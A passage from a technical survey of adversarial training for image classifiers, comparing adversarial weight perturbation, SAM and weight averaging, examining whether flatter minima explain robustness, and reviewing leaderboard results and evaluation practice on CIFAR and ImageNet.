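| Pre-training | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| Robust self-training | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

MART is a version of adversarial training that gives more emphasis to misclassified images. Pre-training starts from a network already trained on other data. Robust self-training adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier.

AWP improved every method by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The gains were largest for TRADES and MART, neither of which used extra data, and the networks trained with these two methods also became slightly more accurate on clean images.

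In *S2O*, a separate group, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), report a similar result with a smaller network. Adding AWP to TRADES raised an 18-layer network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 51.7% on CIFAR-10. With a wide network on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 28.5%.

### Random and oversized weight changes

The direction of the weight change matters greatly. When the AWP paper replaced the worst-case change with a random one, the random change had to be as long as the weights (γ = 1) to flatten the loss landscape as much as AWP did at γ = 0.005. Random changes hardly affected robust accuracy up to γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.6 and above, they reduced it because the networks became hard to train.

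Randomly changing the weights is an inefficient way to raise the loss because so little of the change lies along the gradient. In a network with 11 million weights, that component is typically only about 1/3,300 of the change's length. To first order, a random change therefore affects the loss about 3,300 times less than a worst-case change of the same length.

Small random changes to the weights can still help if the training objective uses them differently. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) penalises the network when weight noise affects its outputs differently on clean and attacked images. Adding this penalty to TRADES and AWP on a wide network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.6% to 30.2% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy also rose on both datasets. However, adding the penalty to TRADES alone made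 each epoch take 42% longer and roughly doubled the memory needed for training.

Worst-case weight perturbations can also be so large that they flatten the loss landscape further but make the network less robust. The AWP paper found clear improvements for perturbation sizes γ between 0.001 and 0.005. At γ = 0.02, the landscape was the flattest of those tested and the gap between training and test robustness was the smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both the training and test images.

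### Does AWP only prevent overfitting?

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, argue that AWP works mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and that resistance to weight changes does not itself make a network harder to fool. They varied the size of the weight change from one-eighth to eight times the usual value. Small changes improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, while large ones reduced it considerably. They attribute the reduction to the network's limited capacity, since resisting large weight changes uses capacity needed to resist input changes.

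They then found that applying the weight change only to adversarial images with a low loss was enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Applying it only to images with a high loss did not prevent overfitting and made the network less robust. This suggests that AWP helps by stopping the network from memorising adversarial images it already handles easily.

Robust weight perturbation changes the weights to raise the loss only on adversarial images whose loss is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 18% for the correct label. A threshold of zero would give ordinary adversarial training, and an infinite one would give adversarial weight perturbation (AWP).

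On a wide network, the method scored 62.9% under 20-step PGD, compared with 58.6% for AWP. Under the C&W attack, which maximises the gap between the highest wrong score and the right score, it scored 56.6%, compared with 55.8% for AWP. The advantage fell from 4.3 points to 0.8, so most of the improvement under PGD did not carry over to an attack with a different loss.

Results with extra data support the overfitting explanation. Rice and colleagues did not see severe robust overfitting when they added 500,000 extra images. AWP's smallest gain under AutoAttack, 0.5 points, came with robust self-training, which also uses extra images. In Yu and colleagues' tests, adding AWP to robust self-training lowered accuracy under C&W from 61.1% to 60.6%.

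The ℓ₂ results on SVHN are harder to explain this way. Ordinary adversarial training lost only 1.8 points of accuracy between its best and last epochs, so there was little late decline to prevent. AWP still raised the best accuracy by 5.7 points, then lost 4.8 points by the last epoch. Part of AWP's benefit can therefore appear before the usual decline begins, and AWP does not always prevent that decline.

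### Weight averaging and other rivals

Averaging the weights over the course of training takes less computation as a way to seek a flat region. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a substitute for an ensemble, a group of adversarially trained networks that make predictions together. Training several networks adversarially takes a lot of computation, whereas averaging uses weights that a single run already produces.

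A common version updates a running average after every training step:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \tau\,\bar w+(1-\tau)\,w$$

*Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) gives 0.995 as a common value for the decay rate τ, so the average covers roughly the last 200 steps. The update needs no extra gradient.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that averaging the weights raised robust accuracy and kept it high for about 25 epochs, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. But *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that the averaged weights also overfitted after the learning rate dropped.

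Changing the attack used in training may remove robust overfitting without perturbing the weights. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes BETA-AT, a method in which the attacker searches directly for a misclassification while the network minimises an ordinary training loss. The best and last epochs of BETA-AT had similar robust accuracy. A network that shows robust overfitting therefore does not necessarily need explicit protection against weight perturbations.

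### Newer combinations

Later methods mostly change which weights they perturb and by how much. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) describes one that perturbs only particularly sensitive layers and another that adapts the size of the perturbation to each layer. Researchers have also tried constraining weight updates to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a separate failure of single-step adversarial training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how, during catastrophic overfitting, a network's accuracy under multi-step attacks can drop suddenly from its peak to nearly zero.

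S2O treats the weights as random variables and penalises correlations between them. Jin and colleagues first presented it in 2022 and tested it more widely in their 2026 paper. It can be combined with AWP, but the results depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10 with a wide network, adding S2O to TRADES and AWP raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 59.7% to 61.1%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 55.9%. In two other tests, the combination improved accuracy under AutoAttack, by 0.7 points for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points for a wide network on CIFAR-100.

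In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) applied weight perturbation to CLIP. Their method, GRACE, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices (LoRA). It perturbs both the images and the weights, and allows more complex weight changes in layers where the loss is more sharply curved. It also trains on clean images and adds a penalty that keeps the network's features similar under both kinds of perturbation.

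GRACE's main advantage was in clean accuracy. On ImageNet it reached 74.2% on clean images and 25.4% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, compared with 58.2% and 26.8% for PMG-AFT, an existing adversarial fine-tuning method. The evaluation used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the cross-entropy version of PGD, so GRACE's robust accuracy could be lower under all four.

The experiments do not show how much of this result comes from perturbing the weights. In Chopra and colleagues' tests, the average adversarial performance score rose from 8.2 with ordinary LoRA training to 22.2 when they added GRACE's weight perturbation, but that step also introduced attacked images. LoRA training with attacked images and no weight perturbation scored 22.5. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 60.0% compared with 72.5%, but GRACE's separate training on clean images could explain some or all of the difference.

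## Do more robust models sit in flatter minima?

Among networks adversarially trained at the same budget, the more robust ones usually sit in flatter regions of the robust loss. Flatness of the clean loss, which SAM targets, predicts robustness poorly. Much of the correlation between robustness and flatness of the robust loss seems to come from robust overfitting and overconfidence, which raise both the robust loss and its sharpness. The correlation therefore does not show that flattening a network makes it robust.

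### Measuring the flatness of the robust loss

The broadest comparison comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They adversarially trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in more than 70 ways, nearly all at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The variants included AWP, TRADES, MART, extra unlabelled images, and different batch sizes, learning rates and activation functions. For each network, they measured how much the robust loss on test images rises when the weights change:

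$$S_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_v\big[L_{\text{rob}}(w+v)\big]-L_{\text{rob}}(w),\qquad S_{\text{worst}}=\max_v L_{\text{rob}}(w+v)-L_{\text{rob}}(w)$$

Both measures limit the change to each layer's weights to ξ times the length of those weights. The average-case measure uses ten random changes with ξ = 0.5. The worst-case measure uses PGD to search for the weight change and the image changes together, with ξ = 0.003. Stutz and colleagues call both measures "flatness", but this report uses "sharpness" because larger values mean a sharper landscape.

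Because the radius is relative to each layer, rescaling the layers hardly affects the results. Stutz and colleagues doubled and halved the convolutional weights of their baseline network, which leaves its predictions essentially the same because a normalisation step follows each convolutional layer. Worst-case sharpness stayed between 6.48 and 6.50, and robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) stayed at 62.8%. The largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505 when the weights doubled and rose to 7,936 when they halved. It also did not correlate with robustness across differently trained networks.

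As in the AWP paper, Stutz and colleagues ran a new attack after every weight change. They also found plots of the loss landscape hard to judge by eye. A network trained with Adam looked less flat than the baseline, but its average-case sharpness was lower (0.56, compared with the baseline's 1.22) and it was more robust. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) still treats a flatter-looking plot as a sign of higher robust accuracy. Its plots show the loss as the weights move a fixed distance, regardless of how large the weights are, so larger weights alone could make a network look flatter.

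### How strong is the correlation?

Across all the networks, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case sharpness and 0.54 with worst-case sharpness. The worst-case measure is noisier. Retraining the baseline changed it from 6.49 to 5.1. Average-case sharpness on training images also predicted robust loss on test images, but less closely.

The same pattern appeared within a single training run. The baseline was most robust after 60 of 150 epochs. As robust overfitting set in, the robust loss on test images and both measures of sharpness rose together. Early stopping led to a flatter point for every method whose robustness it improved.

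The results below are for selected networks, with sharpness measured at the end of training and robust error measured with AutoAttack. Entropy-SGD, like SAM, is a training method that searches for wide regions of low loss. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct label a probability below 100%.

| Training | Robust error, end of training | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust error, early stopping |
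|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |
| AWP, ξ = 0.01 | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 0.57 | 2.26 | 53.4% |
| Batch size of 8 | 58.2% | 1.55 | 12.27 | 58.2% |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| AWP, ξ = 0.001 | 58.7% | 1.44 | 13.82 | 54.6% |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.22 | 6.49 | 54.6% |

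### Flatness of the clean loss

A direction in weight space can be flat for the clean loss and steep for the robust loss. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight of 1 on an input of 1, and weights of zero on 100 other inputs that are all zero. Its score for the right label is 1, and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 lowers this to 0.9. If each of the 100 zero weights is raised to 0.1, the clean score is still 1, because those inputs are zero. But perturbing those inputs now changes the score, so the same attack lowers it by 0.1 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 1.1 and flips the predicted label. A method that uses only the clean loss on this input would not penalise the change in weights.

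Stutz, Hein and Schiele state that flatness of the clean loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness, and their data support this. In *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, they report a correlation of only 0.27 between robust loss and the average-case sharpness of the clean loss. Worst-case sharpness of the clean loss, which is closer to what SAM minimises, rose during robust overfitting in the baseline but showed no clear relationship with robustness across networks.

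The flatness of the clean loss can be a misleading guide to an individual network's robustness. A network trained with a constant learning rate of 0.05 had a flatter clean loss, by both measures, than one trained with extra unlabelled images, but its robust error was higher, at 62.9% compared with 48.9%. The network with the highest average-case sharpness on the clean loss, trained with a tight limit on the size of each weight, had a robust error of 56.5%, one of the better results.

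All these networks used adversarial training, and none used SAM. The correlation of 0.27 is therefore compatible with the small gains that Zhang and colleagues measured from SAM without adversarial training, but it undermines the argument that SAM should make a network robust because it flattens the clean loss.

Robustness can collapse even when the loss under a weak attack barely changes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training. At 12 points during the failure, it measures the loss along the straight line between a network's current weights and a running average of its recent weights. The loss under the training attack stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line, but robustness to ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77%, with most of the drop close to the current weights.

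### Does flatness cause the robustness?

Correlations between robust loss and sharpness call for caution because robust loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose an attack makes a wrong label's score exceed the right one's by 10, so the loss is about 10. A weight change that widens this gap by 10% raises the loss by about 1. Halving all the network's scores leaves its decisions unchanged but halves both the loss and the increase. Networks that differ only in confidence can therefore show a strong correlation between robust loss and sharpness while having the same robust error.

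Label smoothing comes close to this case. It reduced the baseline's robust loss from 3.91 to 2.12 and its average-case sharpness from 1.22 to 0.65, but its robust error only fell from 62.8% to 61.2%. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3. Stutz and colleagues point out that when the robust loss is above this level, lowering it mostly reduces confidence in wrong answers. Many of their networks were above that level at the end of training.

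The correlation is weaker for robust error than for robust loss. Across the 19 methods in the main comparison, the correlation between average-case sharpness and robust error is about 0.66. Among the ten flattest, it is only about 0.2, though this estimate is rough because it comes from ten networks within a narrow range of sharpness. Sharpness seems more useful for identifying networks that have badly overfitted than for ranking the rest.

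Entropy-SGD was the flattest of the 19 on average, but nine of the others had a lower robust error. With early stopping, its robust error was 2.3 percentage points higher than that of plain adversarial training. Some settings outside the main comparison were flatter still. Replacing half the training labels with random ones gave an average-case sharpness of 0.16 and a robust error of 55.4%, 6.5 points higher than training with extra unlabelled images.

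At the end of training, the networks trained with a batch size of 8 and with very weak AWP were sharper than the baseline by both the worst-case and average-case measures, yet their robust errors were about four points lower. Tightening a limit on the size of the weights reduced robust error from 60.4% to 56.5% and worst-case sharpness from 8.61 to 4.58, but raised average-case sharpness from 0 to 0.41. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a method needs at least one kind of flatness to succeed. That claim is harder to refute than one about a single measure, but the small-batch and weak-AWP networks still do not fit it well.

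Methods that deliberately flatten the loss landscape provide better causal evidence than a correlation does. AWP and Entropy-SGD both reduced robust test error at the end of training, but they also made the network fit its training images less closely. Robust error on the training images was 10.7% for the baseline, 43.1% with AWP and 46.1% with Entropy-SGD. Their benefit could therefore come from limiting memorisation, with flatness as a side effect.

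Early stopping helps separate these explanations because it removes most of the overfitting. At the end of training, AWP's robust error was 8.5 points lower than the baseline's. With early stopping, AWP's was 53.6% and the baseline's was 54.6%, a difference of ten images in the 1,000 that Stutz and colleagues tested. The AWP paper's own tests also showed a gain over early stopping, so AWP probably does add some robustness.

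Among eight published models that already use early stopping, the sharper ones tended to be more robust. Stutz and colleagues measured these models, which come from the RobustBench leaderboard. Average-case sharpness has a correlation of about −0.84 with robust loss and about −0.53 with robust error. The most robust model, with a robust error of 40.8%, was also the sharpest on average, at 0.70. As a group, however, the eight were flatter and more robust than most of Stutz and colleagues' own networks, which they take as confirmation that flatness and robustness go together.

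The flattest of the eight models had an average-case sharpness of 0.08 and a robust error of 45.8%. It classified 85% of clean images correctly, but its clean loss was 1.84, which corresponds to a typical probability of only about 16% for the right label. Its flatness probably reflects this low confidence. Eight models with different architectures and training data cannot establish a general rule, but they show that the correlation Stutz and colleagues found among their own networks need not hold elsewhere.

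Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025) also found exceptions in larger networks. In *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, they trained wide residual networks with 28 and 34 layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They compared centralised training with decentralised training, in which several copies of a network learn from different parts of the data and repeatedly average their weights with those of neighbouring copies.

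At small perturbation budgets, such as 3/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, the decentralised networks were both flatter and more robust under AutoAttack. At 8/255 they were sometimes sharper than the centralised ones, but still more robust. Cao and colleagues found that centralised training had a noticeably higher training error at this budget. They used very large batches, and plain SGD did not fit the adversarial images well at that batch size, so the difference in robustness may come from how well each method trained the network.

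### Does adversarial training flatten the weight landscape?

Stutz and colleagues compared networks trained at nearly the same budget. Studies that compare adversarial training with ordinary training, or a large budget with a small one, have often found the opposite, that more adversarial training goes with a sharper landscape. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (2019) reports that an ordinarily trained network had the smoothest landscape in its plots, while networks trained on FGSM and PGD attacks had sharper ones.

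A linear classifier shows one way this can happen. Under an ℓ₂ budget ε, the best attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖. The length ‖w‖ is itself a curved function of the weights, so the attack adds curvature to the loss in every direction at right angles to w. For one example, the added curvature is

$$q\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|}$$

where q is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label under attack. With q = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 2, the attack adds 0.025. Doubling the budget doubles this amount if the other two values stay the same.

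*Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (Yamada, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) derived this result for the special case q = ½. The proof assumes that the gradient is zero for each training example separately, which requires every attacked example to lie exactly on the decision boundary. This would not happen with real data. The paper's experiments are more convincing than its theorem. For a linear classifier distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s, the largest Hessian eigenvalues grew almost in proportion to the budget. Training on random noise of the same size did not sharpen the landscape in this way.

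Yamada and colleagues also trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with attack sizes from 0 to 16/255. Training with larger attacks gave sharper loss landscapes, and the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew from 5.1 to 22.0 points. But they measured each network under attacks of the size used to train it, so the loss changed along with the network. The results do not show which network would be sharper, or more robust, under the same attack.

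In deep networks, the worst attack can also change abruptly as the weights move. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues illustrate this in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) with the loss log(1 + e^{θx}), where θ is a single weight and the input x is 1. If the attack can shift x by up to 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 when θ is positive and 0.4 when it is negative. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 is half the input, so it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ crosses zero. If the attack can shift x by up to 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss has its minimum at θ = 0, where the classifier ignores its input.

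Liu and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues rose consistently as the attack budget grew. When they moved the weights along the sharpest direction, the attacks changed greatly and robust error rose steeply. Moving the same distance in a random direction left both almost unchanged. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) finds that small weight changes also raise the loss drastically when attacks may change only a limited number of pixels, and that the loss landscape becomes less smooth as that limit rises.

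Low confidence may again explain some of this sharpening. Yamada and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 99% training accuracy without attacks but only 48% when they trained and attacked it at 16/255. A network that fits its training data this poorly is usually less confident, and so has higher curvature under cross-entropy, whether or not adversarial training leads to sharper minima in general.

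Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, used the squared loss, which avoids this problem, and found the opposite. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a residual network and a vision transformer, using the whole training set for every step. In standard training, the largest Hessian eigenvalue usually rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed near that level. Gradient descent becomes unstable above it. In adversarial training, the eigenvalue also rose at first, but tended to fall well below 2/η later. Training on images with small random changes did not have this effect.

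Feng and Paudice's way of measuring sharpness limits this result. They held the adversarial images fixed while computing the Hessian, as most such studies do, because tracking how the attack changes with the weights takes too much computation. For the linear classifier, this removes the added curvature qε/‖w‖ completely. Cao and colleagues avoid the Hessian partly for this reason. Feng and Paudice also trained on the whole dataset at every step, which is unusual in practice, so adversarial training with small batches may behave differently.

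Feng and Paudice also analyse a model with two weights, x and y, whose output is y multiplied by the sum of x and the attacker's change. The target output is zero. Without an attack, either weight can be zero at the minimum, and gradient descent can settle where the curvature is close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With an attack of size c, the output is guaranteed to stay at zero only if y is zero, and the curvature there is (|x| + c)². They prove that, for small learning rates and under mild conditions, training also brings x close to zero. If η = 0.01, c = 0.1 and x ends at 0.1, the curvature is 0.04, whereas it can be about 200 without an attack. The minimum is flat and the model is perfectly robust, but only because its output no longer depends on its input.

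## When is each method worth its cost?

SAM is worth using when the main aim is better clean accuracy, and it also gives some resistance to tiny attacks. Anyone who expects a deliberate attacker needs adversarial training. AWP adds little computation and is worth trying when training images are scarce. However, the most robust public models are ahead mainly because of generated images, large networks and long training.

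### Five options compared

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. Except in the AWP row, the clean accuracies and the results at 2/255 are for 18-layer networks trained by Wei et al. and Zhang et al. The adversarial training results at 8/255 and the 0% for standard training (from RobustBench) are for wide networks under AutoAttack.

| Option | Gradient computations per update | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Main failure |
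|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 94.6% | 8.9% at 2/255, 0% at 8/255 | Tiny changes fool it |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 2 | 94.7% | 15.6% at 2/255, probably near 0% at 8/255 | Protection fades by 2/255 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ₂ budget 16/255 | 11 | 94.5% | 61.7% at 2/255 | Little evidence at larger budgets |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 11 | 84.5% | 78.4% at 2/255, about 53% at 8/255 | Lower clean accuracy, robust overfitting |
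| The same with AWP | 12 | 3.6 points lower to 0.7 higher than without AWP | 0.5 to 3.1 points higher at 8/255 than without AWP | Gain shrinks with extra data |

SAM's low compute requirement is a weaker reason to choose it than it appears from the table, because adversarial training with a single-step attack also needs only two gradient computations per update. RobustBench lists an 18-layer network trained this way with 83.3% clean accuracy and 43.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. Single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, so anyone using it should test the network against PGD during training.

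The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the dataset and the norm. In *VanillaBench*, the average gap to ordinary models of the same or a related architecture is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but 3.5 points at an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. At ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, the gaps are 8.5 and 17.5 points. The CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points when only models with identical architectures are compared. These averages include models published as early as 2018, and the best recent ones lose much less.

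### The most robust public models

In early April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the 8/255 budget still came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. That leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026. The top network on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard came from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), with 75.2% clean and 42.7% robust accuracy.

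*VanillaBench* names a different CIFAR-10 model as the most robust, a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network that scores 75.3% under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second, because an attack adapted to the modification reduced its accuracy to 73.1%. (One figure caption in *VanillaBench* puts the highest robust accuracy at 64%, which the paper's own data contradict.)

The two first-place networks share most of their recipe:

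1. A diffusion model, a kind of image generator, produces millions of new labelled images that resemble the training set.
2. Each batch mixes these with original images, and ten PGD steps turn them all into adversarial examples.
3. The network minimises the TRADES loss, with slightly softened labels.
4. The program keeps a running average of the weights, which becomes the final network.

Neither list of settings includes SAM or AWP. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million distinct generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated that each adversarial training update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

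*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reported first place on AutoAttack's own leaderboard in 2020, both with and without extra data. By April 2026, its two networks ranked 33rd and 56th on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with robust accuracies of 60.0% and 56.2%. On CIFAR-100, the highest entry that mentions AWP ranked 19th, with a robust accuracy of 31.2%.

### What each ingredient adds

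Generated images make the largest measured difference. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained wide 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of them, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
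| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The first million generated images added 9.0 points, and the next 49 million added only 1.2. The extra images did not lengthen training, because every epoch used 50,000 images however many were available. Image quality also mattered, since robust accuracy with a million images fell from 63.4% to 57.8% when the generator took five refinement steps per image instead of 20.

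Robust overfitting disappeared with 500,000 or more generated images, so AWP would probably help less with this training than with training on the original images alone. Its half-point gain with robust self-training suggests the same.

Plentiful data also makes longer training worthwhile. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.6% to 53.1%.

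In the closest comparison, increasing the network from 36 million to 267 million weights raised the score from 63.4% to 65.5%, with a million generated images and the same training schedule. But a larger network is not always the better use of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues gave a network of 79 million weights the same training computation as Wang, Pang and colleagues' best network, which has 267 million. The smaller network was trained on more data and reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger one.

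The effect of weight averaging is harder to isolate because it changes how well other techniques work. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* tested CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another. Without averaging, CutMix reached about the same best robust accuracy as ordinary cropping, but with averaging it was 3.1 points better. When training with a million generated images, however, Wang, Pang and colleagues found CutMix half a point worse than ordinary cropping.

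Weight averaging is the only part of the leading recipe with a clear link to flat minima. It still raised robust accuracy when extra images had already removed robust overfitting, so preventing overfitting isn't its only benefit. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* suggests that networks from different points in training make different mistakes, and that averaging their weights combines them much as an ensemble would. This explanation does not depend on flatness.

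### Scaling and its limits

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict the robust loss from the number of weights N and the number of training images D. The basic form is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. In the versions they used for forecasting, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The formulas predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

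To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, assuming they classified all the other images correctly. The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Excluding those raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The agreement between the two 90% figures is suggestive at most, because only three people took part, all from the project, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people.

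No later entry had beaten their network on the leaderboard by April 2026. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) investigated why progress is so hard. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 20. A set that extends in so many dimensions passes close to almost every image, so an attacker can reach it with a small change to the image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the best had sets with far more dimensions than real photographs. This correlation does not show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

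*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models under attacks that did not use the models' gradients, including random noise, masks and changes of style. A tenfold increase in model size cut the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data cut it by 3.2%. The larger effect of model size is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, where the first generated images made up for a training set of only 50,000 images.

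### Choosing ρ and γ

SAM behaves like SGD if ρ is too small, and the network cannot fit its training data if ρ is too large, as happened to Mason-Williams and colleagues' network at ρ = 0.5. For clean accuracy, 0.05 is a sensible starting value to compare with a few larger and smaller ones on held-out images. Resistance to tiny attacks on CIFAR kept improving up to about ρ = 0.4, but ρ = 0.3 already lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. Deng and Pang's bound on curvature depends on the batch size and learning rate as well as ρ, which is a reason to retune ρ after changing either.

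A fixed ρ also means different things at different stages of training. To second order, SAM's weight change v raises the loss to

$$L(w+v) \approx L(w) + \rho\,\|g\| + \tfrac12\rho^2 h$$

where g is the gradient and h is the curvature in its direction. With ρ = 0.05 and h = 10, the curvature term is 0.0125. If the gradient has length 2 early in training, the slope term is 0.1, eight times as large. Once the gradient has shrunk to 0.1, the slope term is only 0.005. SAM therefore mostly penalises steep slopes at first, and curvature becomes important late in training.

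Wang and colleagues designed LE-SAM to correct this. Its radius is about σ/‖g‖, where σ is a constant target for the rise in the loss. With σ = 0.01, the radius is 0.005 when the gradient has length 2 and 0.1 when it has length 0.1. At length 0.01 the radius would be 1, so LE-SAM sets a maximum radius. Whenever that maximum applies, LE-SAM is ordinary SAM with a fixed radius. LE-SAM also reduces σ towards zero in the last epochs. It still needs two gradient computations per step, and it has three main settings (the starting σ, the maximum radius and the length of the final reduction), while SAM has one.

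For AWP, a sensible starting range for γ is 0.001 to 0.005. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* used 0.005 for its wide networks and 0.01 for its comparison across datasets. The best value differed between ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, so γ needs tuning for each. If the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on held-out images keeps widening late in training, γ is probably too small. If both accuracies are lower than without AWP, γ is too large.

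### A minimum test for claims of robustness

Before claiming that flat-minimum training makes a classifier robust, researchers should do at least the following:

1. Run all of AutoAttack on the finished network.
2. Report an attack without gradients separately. Square Attack is one choice. Another is SPSA, which estimates the slope from small random changes to the image and needs no backpropagation. If either does more damage than PGD, the network's gradients are misleading.
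3. Test several budgets, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and at least one ℓ₂ budget.
4. Compare with SGD after tuning its learning rate, batch size and weight decay. If SAM trains for 100 epochs, SGD should have the option of 200.
5. Train adversarially at several small budgets, choose the network whose clean accuracy matches the flat-minimum one, and compare their robust accuracies.

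The published CIFAR-10 results for SAM fail the fifth check, because weak adversarial training was far more robust at nearly equal clean accuracy.

Salvatore and colleagues note that even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. The limit is least reliable for networks with unusual components. One RobustBench entry, which adds a differential-equation layer to an existing robust network, fell from 71.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 64.2% when the attacker also used adversarial examples built on the original network. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a second classifier to existing robust models and warns that its abrupt internal switches can make gradient-based attacks fail. Wang therefore also attacks substitute models with usable gradients. This problem is less likely with SAM and AWP because they change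 only the training.

Testing several norms can considerably change how robust a model appears. *Auto-ART* (2026), which automates such tests, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten models. Its check for misleading gradients detected 11 of 12 known cases.

Measuring small differences also requires enough test images. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 1.6 with 1,000. Variation between training runs can be smaller than this sampling error. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained one network five times and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

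### Two teams, two choices

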